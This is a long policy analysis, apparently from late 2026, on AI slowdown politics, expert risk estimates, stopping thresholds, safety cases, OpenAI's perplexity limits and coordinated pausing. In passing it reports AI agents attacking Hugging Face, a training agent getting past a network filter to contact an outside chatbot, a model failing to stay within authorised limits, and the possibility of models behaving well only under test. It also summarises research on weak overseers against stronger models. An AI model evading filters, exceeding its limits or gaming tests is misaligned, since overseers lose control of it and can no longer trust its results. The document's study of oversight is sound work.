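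The politicians who could have required a slowdown mostly reasoned in terms of winning the AI race. President Trump called the warnings "a hoax", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing regulation would mean losing the race to China. House Democrats did demand that Congress cancel a recess to pass AI rules, and a Republican senator proposed a compulsory "kill switch". Vance told the companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop. Nothing prevents a company from stopping alone, but his answer ignores the competitive pressure the companies were describing.

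The warnings of 30 November were more specific. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column headlined "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!", describes several of them. Amodei asked for laws that would let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. Altman and Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on superintelligence, and for labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said in an interview that week that there was no way forward without regulation.

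The headline goes too far, because none of these people asked for a stop and Amodei rejects one in his essay. But VandeHei and Allen are right about the gap between words and results. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, they found "no new laws, no real enforcement". The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House and taken some steps of their own. Eleven weeks is a short time to pass a law, but it is a large part of the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.

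David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, gave VandeHei and Allen's readers another reason for inaction. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large labs could afford to comply and start-ups could not. A company's support for rules it stands to gain from is weak evidence that they are needed, even when the company is right. The main remedy is evidence from people who don't depend on the companies.

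### Public and expert opinion

The public was already worried in 2023. In American polls that Miotti and Wasil cite, 83% of respondents thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and 82% preferred to slow AI development, while 8% preferred to speed it up. In a British poll, 78% supported a global watchdog and 74% wanted the government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. Control AI, the campaign group Miotti and Wasil worked for, commissioned the British poll. Respondents also give nothing up by agreeing with a pollster, and people who favour a slowdown may care more about other issues when they vote.

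These polls recorded opinions without testing whether learning about the danger had changed them. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) has the same limitation. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade or two, and later chose whether AI progress should speed up, continue at its present rate, slow down or pause indefinitely. Their answers can show whether people who see more danger also want stricter limits, but not whether seeing the danger led them to want those limits. Someone who dislikes AI companies may, for that reason, both rate the danger highly and want to stop them. A better test would be to show arguments about extinction to a random half of the respondents and then compare the two groups' support for limits.

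In the 2026 race experiment, participants responded to their opponents and to the fear of falling behind as well as to the level of risk. This is some indirect evidence that a person's support for limits in a survey may be a poor guide to what they would do as the head of a company in a close race.

Among experts, incidents seem to have changed more minds than arguments. Amodei had known the case for slowing down since at least 2023, but he attributes his change of position to the faster progress of summer 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees know the technology well, but anonymous reports do not show how common such views are.

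Lack of attention cannot explain the lack of new laws. The Week reports that one of Coxon's posts, which accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, had over 172 million views. Some people may have been counted more than once, and many will have scrolled past, but few warnings about any technology have reached so large an audience. If most of the public already favoured a slowdown and the heads of the leading companies were asking for one, something besides awareness was missing.

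### When warnings led to restraint

Earlier warnings about dangerous technologies give some idea of what that might be.

| Case | Warning | What followed | What else was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Eleven American scientists asked colleagues to defer certain gene-splicing experiments | Researchers appear to have complied for seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules | A small field, a short stop, public funders who could withhold grants and almost no commercial interest |
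| Ozone layer, 1974–87 | Two chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone | Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later to end it | Few producers, possible substitutes and trade restrictions on countries that stayed out |
| Early nuclear arms, 1945–50 | Scientists on the American bomb project warned of an arms race and proposed international control | Talks on international control failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union both went on to build hydrogen bombs | Deep distrust, secrecy, no agreed inspections and a large military prize |
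| Climate change, since 1988 | Scientists warned about greenhouse gases, and governments set up the IPCC to assess the evidence | Governments signed several treaties, but yearly emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels are more than half as high again as in 1990 | Dependence on fossil fuels, immediate costs, benefits that all countries share and weak penalties |

The scientists who held back in 1974 gave up very little. They deferred a few kinds of experiment while they worked out how to contain the organisms, and most of the work then resumed. Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, was not founded until 1976. A pause on frontier AI would interrupt the main business of companies that are already very large. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists profit among the obstacles to pacing and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both been heading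 for potentially record-breaking stock market flotations, although OpenAI postponed its own while it worked on safety.

The ozone case involved large industries, so it is a better guide to what a binding limit would need. It also shows how long awareness can take to have an effect. Thirteen years passed between the chemists' warning and the Montreal Protocol. In that time the United States banned most CFC spray cans, scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the largest producer, DuPont, came to support international limits. Governments signed the protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole, but they had enough evidence to act and a fairly cheap way to do so.

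The nuclear case suggests that distrustful rivals can agree when they can check on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control in the 1940s, although both understood what the bomb could do. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war the year before, and they could detect most such tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections.

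People were aware of the risk in all four cases, so awareness cannot explain why only some ended in restraint. Restraint was more likely when it required little sacrifice, when few parties had to take part, and when those parties could detect or punish cheating. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, particularly because several conditions changed together in each. Frontier AI has few developers, just as the CFC industry had few producers. In most other ways it looks more like the early nuclear case, because the leading states see a strategic advantage in it and do much of the work in secret.

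AI has also had no equivalent of the ozone hole. The attack on Hugging Face was a visible warning, but it hurt nobody. Ruwitch (2026), in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, cites the China specialist Kyle Chan, who thinks Beijing most fears that a Chinese model will be used to attack a critical system in China. An attack like that might persuade the government faster than any report. But a safety policy cannot rely on such an event, because one might come too late or be too large to survive.

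### Can warnings make the race worse?

Investors and governments who hear a warning that AI could overpower humanity also learn how powerful AI might become, and some of them may conclude that they should build it first. A precedent is the letter that the physicist Leo Szilard drafted in 1939 for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt. It warned that a new kind of extremely powerful bomb might be possible and hinted at German interest, and it helped to start the American bomb programme. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and by 1945 Szilard was petitioning against using the American one on Japan.

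Something similar has happened in AI. Musk signed the March 2023 pause letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Amodei presents the founding of Anthropic as a way to reduce the risks of AI by building it carefully. Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?* reports that President Trump answered the warnings of September 2026 with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

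In the two-developer game, such a warning raises the developers' estimates of both the risk and the value of winning. Suppose both put the risk of catastrophe at 3%, low enough for both to race. After a warning, they raise their estimate to 6%. With the original prizes of 80 points for winning and 20 for losing, they are now in the assurance game and can sustain joint restraint. But suppose the warning also leads them to value winning at 110 points and losing at −10. The risk at which joint restraint becomes stable then rises from 3.75% to 7.5%, so at 6% each developer still does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

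The usual reply is that AI companies advertise AI's power far more effectively than their critics do. Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots, and investors can read the companies' sales figures. This reply is convincing for 2026, when a rival government would learn little from another warning, but less so for earlier years, when few people took such systems seriously and one worried founder could add a company to the race.

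The effect of a warning also depends on its content. People who hear that AI will give its owner decisive power have a reason to build it quickly. They have no such reason if they are warned instead that nobody could control a superintelligence, because they would gain nothing by building one first. Many public statements contain both messages, and a government can respond to whichever it prefers. Amodei, for example, warns both that people could lose control of AI and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

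Warnings can also backfire by discrediting the people who give them. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei blamed some earlier campaigners for using quasi-religious language and demanding extreme action without enough evidence. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei caricatures people more worried than he is and uses "doomerism" as a slur. Neither can show who is right about the backlash without a comparison of how audiences respond to mild and severe warnings. Amodei's own essay was carefully qualified, but eight months later Trump still accused him of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

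## At what estimated risk should scaling stop?

A developer that believes AI could cause a catastrophe still has to decide when to stop scaling. It could set a fixed limit, X, and not scale any system whose estimated risk of catastrophe exceeds it. Somebody would have to choose X, define catastrophe, decide which systems and what period the estimate covers, and produce an estimate that rivals and governments will accept.

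### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A risk threshold is a probability of catastrophe, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, above which training or release must not go ahead. It directly limits the risk people care about, and it applies to any system, however its developers built it. But it requires estimating the probability of an event that has never happened.

A capability threshold is a stated ability of a model, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards or a stop. Evaluators testing for the ability can miss it, because a model may fail a test that it would pass with better tools or more attempts. Another problem is that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

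A compute threshold is an amount of training compute at which developers take on a duty or must stop. Developers can calculate training compute before they start, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. However, compute is a poor guide to danger, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less of it. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years, which is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act.

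A government could use all three by deciding how much risk to tolerate, asking experts which abilities would push the risk above that level, and using compute to choose which models to test. Before the Paris summit of 2025, the think tank CFG recommended something similar in *AI risk thresholds*. It wanted governments to start with compute and a few abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself or improve its own code, and to replace these with numerical limits as the science matured. It noted that regulators of radiation and food had also relied on expert consensus when they had little data.

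### What experts estimate

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its 2023 survey, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. It asked about the same outcome again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports a median of 10%, double the 2023 figure. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

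Other surveys covered different people and different disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports an AI expert panel's views on a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed American national security professionals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise after seeing the group's answers.

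| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | None stated | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | Median 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid |
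| The same panel | The same | By 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| US national security professionals, published September 2026 | AI causes at least 10 million deaths | By 2050 | 40% gave at least a 5% chance |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | More than 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

These answers can't be averaged. A loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but is far less severe than extinction. The AI Impacts question has no end date, so its 10% can't be converted to a yearly risk.

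Current and former researchers at AI developers have given their own estimates. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, although he called the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article about twelve interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Palisade acknowledges that it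 found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

The surveys have a milder version of this problem. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many others refused for the same reason, the published figures are too high. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups responded at similar rates, but the opinions of people who did not reply are unknown. There is also a bias in the other direction, because AI Impacts drew its sample from published papers. Frontier companies now publish less, so it probably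 reached too few of the people who know the newest models.

The wording of a question can shift researchers' forecasts by decades. In the 2024 survey, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the extinction question is more robust, because in 2023 four versions of it all produced medians of 5% or 10%. This suggests that phrasing has less effect on that question, but people can give consistent answers to a question that none of them knows how to answer. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could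 Kill Humans*, he said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

### How the figures compare with limits elsewhere

A 1% limit on risk means little unless it specifies a period. At 1% a year, the risk of a catastrophe is about 9.6% over ten years (1 − 0.99^10) and about 39% over fifty. The table converts some limits and estimates to a ten-year period, assuming that each risk stays constant.

| Risk | Limit or estimate | Over ten years |
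|---|---|---|
| A type of failure that would destroy an airliner | Limit: 1 in a billion per flight hour | 0.003%, at 3,000 hours a year |
| Damage to the core of a nuclear reactor | Common target: 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.1% |
| Death of a member of the British public from an industrial hazard | Highest tolerable risk: 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.1% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity, if progress is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute's median expert: 10% by 2100 | 1.4% |
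| AI kills everyone | Hinton: 10% within a decade | 10% |

Most of these limits concern accidents that would kill hundreds or thousands of people at worst, so one might expect a much stricter limit for extinction. The British figure sets a minimum standard even if future generations are given no weight. Extinction would kill every member of the public, so each person's risk of dying from AI is at least as high as the risk of extinction. If nobody should bear more than a 1 in 10,000 risk from an industry each year, the yearly risk of extinction from AI can't be higher than that either, and Hinton's figure is about a hundred times higher.

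Engineers can also check their figures against experience, which nobody can do with an estimate of extinction. Aviation regulators started from an accident rate of roughly one per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of accidents to failures in the aircraft's systems. They divided that tenth among about a hundred possible failures, which gave one per billion flight hours for each. Nuclear power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five melted down in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That rate, about one per 4,000 reactor-years, is worse than the target, though much of the experience comes from older designs.

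AI could bring far greater benefits than a reactor, so these limits may be too strict for it. About 60 million people die every year, and a medical revolution that arrived a year earlier could save many lives. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept a higher X for that reason. But the benefits justify taking a risk now only if waiting would not make it much smaller. If a two-year delay cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, it would save about 400 million lives in expectation, more than three times the number of people who die of all causes in two years.

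It is also unclear which risk the rule should cover. Most of the survey estimates cover all future AI, while a developer decides about one model at a time. Hubinger can therefore call present models safe enough and the next decade very dangerous without contradicting himself. A limit for each model is easier to apply, but small risks add up. If the industry trained twenty models and each carried an independent 0.5% risk, the total would be about 9.5%. An overall limit would have to be divided among companies and models, much as aviation regulators divided theirs among possible failures.

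Few surveys have asked people what X should be. The Institute for Security and Technology asked a similar question, and 61% of its respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey, but the respondents included former senior officials and retired officers, who have little obvious reason to favour a slowdown. AI researchers are more divided. In a 2024 survey, 34% said a faster pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. About half of them saw at least a 10% risk, so some evidently did not think a risk that high called for slowing down.

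### The Compton constant

During the Second World War, physicists on the American bomb project considered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, disputed the story and said the calculations had shown the reaction to be impossible, so the project may never have had such a threshold.

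In 2025 Max Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the term "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, for the probability that a race to build AI as capable as humans ends in the loss of human control. Tegmark wanted AI companies to calculate and publish this probability because he thought a figure that several of them agreed on would create the political will for shared safety rules. His own estimate was above 90%.

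Tegmark and his colleagues treated oversight as a contest between a weaker AI overseer and a stronger AI system. They rated both sides the way chess players are rated and had language models play four games, including a debate and a search for malicious code. When the stronger side was 400 points ahead, the overseer won about half of the debates but only 9% to 14% of the other games. These results measure how failures of oversight relate to a gap in ability. They don't show how large the gap will be, or how closely these games resemble an attempt to escape, so the figure of 90% still depends heavily on judgement.

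A developer could also estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the three conditions for loss of control. Suppose it puts the chance of dangerous abilities at 20%, the chance of a harmful tendency in a model that has them at 20%, and the chance that its controls then fail at 25%. The product is 1%. If all three guesses are three times too low, the true figure is 27%, and if they are three times too high, it is about 0.04%. Tests can narrow this range, but they take many trials. A model that behaves well in 3,000 independent trials probably misbehaves less than once in 1,000. Showing that it misbehaves less than once in a million would take about three million flawless trials, and the result would hold in actual use only if the model behaved the same way there as in the tests.

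The calculation could also be wrong. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. If there is a 1% chance that a developer has made a similar error, the actual risk could be much higher than a calculated three in a million.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that the risk is below a limit. The regulator can refuse permission without proving that the system is dangerous. British regulators made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

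An AI developer could argue that its model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that its controls would stop the model if it tried, or that the model has no tendency to try. The first argument is the simplest, but it will stop working as models improve. To rely on controls, a developer would have to let testers attack those controls using a model of similar ability. Arguing that the model has no tendency to try requires the deepest understanding of the model. Behaviour alone is weak evidence, since a model might recognise tests and behave well only during them.

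A regulator who receives a safety case still has to decide how safe is safe enough. But the safety case makes the reasoning visible, so a critic can challenge one step instead of arguing about a single number. However, a company can also write one as a formality. After a British Nimrod military aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that work on its safety case had started from the assumption that the aircraft was safe.

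Mowshowitz has a similar worry about the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. He doubts that anyone could write a rule for such reports that a determined company couldn't game, and he asks who would audit them.

### Objections to stopping on an estimate

The estimates vary so widely that critics can fairly call them opinions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys have well-documented biases and that different framings can produce substantially different results. The results also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023.

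Rules for combining estimates can help if everyone agrees on them in advance. Suppose five assessors give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%, so if X were 10%, scaling would stop under the mean but not the median. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 3.5%. The choice of method matters only when X lies within the range of the estimates. If X were 1 in 10,000, all five estimates would exceed it, and scaling would stop under any method of averaging. Someone who rejects the stopping rule because experts disagree therefore has to explain why X should be as high as a few percent.

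A more practical difficulty is that developers would estimate the risk of their own systems. A company that loses money by stopping has a reason to estimate the risk as low, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's staff shows how that can happen without anybody lying. The natural remedy is to have outsiders make the estimate. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei would give the testing to public agencies or licensed third parties. But outsiders need access to the company's evidence, and the company should not be able to choose or dismiss them.

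Amodei's deeper objection is that developers and governments can change the risk, so it is wrong to imagine AI as a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". The surveys support him on this point. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress would. In the Delphi study, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five when the experts assumed pragmatic precautions.

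But this is an argument against a single number for all of AI, and a risk threshold doesn't need one. Reactor designers' choices also change the risk, and they recalculate it for each design until it is low enough. A developer could do the same for a particular training run with particular safeguards. Amodei already uses an unstated threshold. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out that he was wrong. Outsiders could at least check a published number.

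### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

OpenAI has proposed limits that don't require estimating the risk. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text that its developers kept out of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The more probability it assigns to the tokens that actually come next, the lower its perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity.

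Pachocki published scores for how well OpenAI's models predict the company's internal computer code, where lower is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and the later model about 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

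He wants developers to agree not to pass a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and agreed that the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on whether people can monitor the models.

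Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute because it falls when developers improve training methods as well as when they use more chips. Pachocki also names four weaknesses.

- Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- A perplexity score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, such as hacking or designing a virus.
- The score misses improvements made after the main training phase. When a model reasons step by step, it becomes much more capable, but its perplexity stays the same.
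- No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger leaps in ability.

The third weakness is the most damaging for a safety limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's score could have allowed nearly all of that progress.

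The problem of comparison looks easier to solve. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a score of 0.819. The two scores are comparable because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. For companies that divide it differently, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested measuring the error per byte instead of per token. Companies would also need a shared test that none of them could study in advance. Even then, a company that wanted to stay within a limit could make its score look worse, for instance by leaving out training data that resembled the test.

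Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI has not proposed a first limit, a body to verify the scores or a penalty for passing the limit. A limit that takes effect before the abilities Pachocki expects at 0.70 must lie above that score, and at least one OpenAI model has already reached 0.76, so there is little room left to set one.

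## What can AI companies do together without a law?

AI companies can test their models, warn one another and delay training without waiting for a government. Promising each other a delay is harder because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) combines these steps into a plan for frontier developers. The plan is a useful standard for judging what the companies have done since.

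### The coordinated pausing scheme

The scheme has five steps.

1. **Testing.** Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes, manipulating people or helping to design a biological weapon.
2. **Individual pause.** If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released and publishes no related research.
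3. **Matching pause.** The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who stop work on their own similar models.
4. **Analysis.** The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. **Resumption.** Work restarts when the model meets a safety threshold, which can be stricter than the one it failed.

This is coordination because rival developers pause too. A developer can report a bad test result without falling behind them, so it has less reason to play one down. But the rivals have to pause because of a danger that someone else found in another company's model, which gives them a strong reason to argue that their own models are different.

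Alaga and Schuett do not say what counts as a "similar" model or how bad a result must be to trigger a pause. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but the experts might disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

The scheme comes in four versions.

| Version | Who decides on a pause | What a developer risks by carrying on | Weaknesses that Alaga and Schuett name |
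|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer, under public pressure | Bad publicity | One developer who refuses may be enough to cause severe harm; developers can run tests in ways that let their models pass |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, under a contract with one another | A contractual penalty | It may break antitrust law; a developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every participant's models | Breach of its contract with the auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power; drawing out dangerous behaviour to test for it can itself be dangerous |
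| Legal requirement | A regulator, advised by the auditor | Fines | Laws take time; companies may lobby to weaken them; regulators may not enforce them |

A penalty deters a company only if it exceeds what the company gains by carrying on. A company that expects to earn an extra $1 billion by staying ahead during a pause would rather pay a $500 million penalty than stop, so Alaga and Schuett suggested tying penalties to revenue. They thought the mutual auditor offered the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept, and they wanted a legal requirement eventually.

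All versions of a coordinated pause share some weaknesses. A developer in the lead could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its rivals back, and one that is behind could do so to catch up. Researchers could keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, then apply the improvements all at once to a large one. Safety research can also make models more capable, so a pause that permits it does not stop progress completely.

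Alaga and Schuett thought the fear that China would catch up was overblown, partly because they believed Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier models. That argument is much weaker now, because Chinese models follow American ones closely enough that a long American pause could eliminate most of the lead.

### Which steps exist

By late 2026 companies were carrying out most of the steps separately. Outside testing before release was fairly common. METR's *Updates* include pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

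Rival companies can also test each other's models without a law. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes how the two companies did this in August 2025, running their own safety tests on each other's public models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's reasoning models at least as well aligned as its own, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well at resisting attempts to get round their safety training. The models were already public, so a bad result could not have stopped their release.

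AI companies have paused work and investigated failures, but they have no common definition of a failed test and no agreement to stop when a rival's model fails one. Each company decides for itself when to resume.

### What the companies have paused or delayed

OpenAI has stopped training twice. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

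The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

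Anthropic says no particular incident prompted its training delay. The table compares OpenAI's decisions with that delay and with Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help build its successor.

| Decision | Length | What continued | Cost | Can outsiders confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks; its largest planned reinforcement-learning run waited until 28 August | Other work, including the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which began on 3 September | About two weeks of the affected training | Not directly |
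| OpenAI's September pause | No end date; until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Work on less capable models | "A real competitive cost", in OpenAI's words | Not directly |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given at the time | Sales of earlier models | Income from an October launch | They can see that the model is not on sale, but not the test results |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models | Part of a lead that is rarely more than a few months | Partly, through a stock market filing |
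| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days for each new frontier model | Safety and security work with the new model; all research with older ones | Up to two weeks of faster research per model | Not without access to internal records |

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The best evidence available to outsiders is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. It disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the new model's weights from theft. Companies can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. But Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to proceed.

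The financial cost is also hard to judge. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the decision. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It probably lost more from its earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote that the company had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

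The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model to develop new ones. They lose only the advantage the newest model would have given them for those two weeks. Anthropic also decides which projects count as exempt safety work, and a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. Its transfers of staff to safety work are even harder to assess, because outsiders can't tell what those people would otherwise have done.

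The companies made these decisions separately, and none made its pause depend on a rival's or stopped because another had. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was postponing its training run.

This limits how much the pauses could slow the frontier. If two equally advanced companies each stop training for six weeks, one after the other, one of them is always training, so the best available model may improve almost as fast as before. If they stop during the same six weeks, neither falls behind the other, and the best available model doesn't improve unless a third company overtakes them.

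### Embedded evaluators

To pause together, companies would each need some assurance that the others had stopped. Evaluators embedded in the companies could provide it. In his September plan, Amodei wanted these evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.

Anthropic began hosting six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the designs because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it, according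 to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

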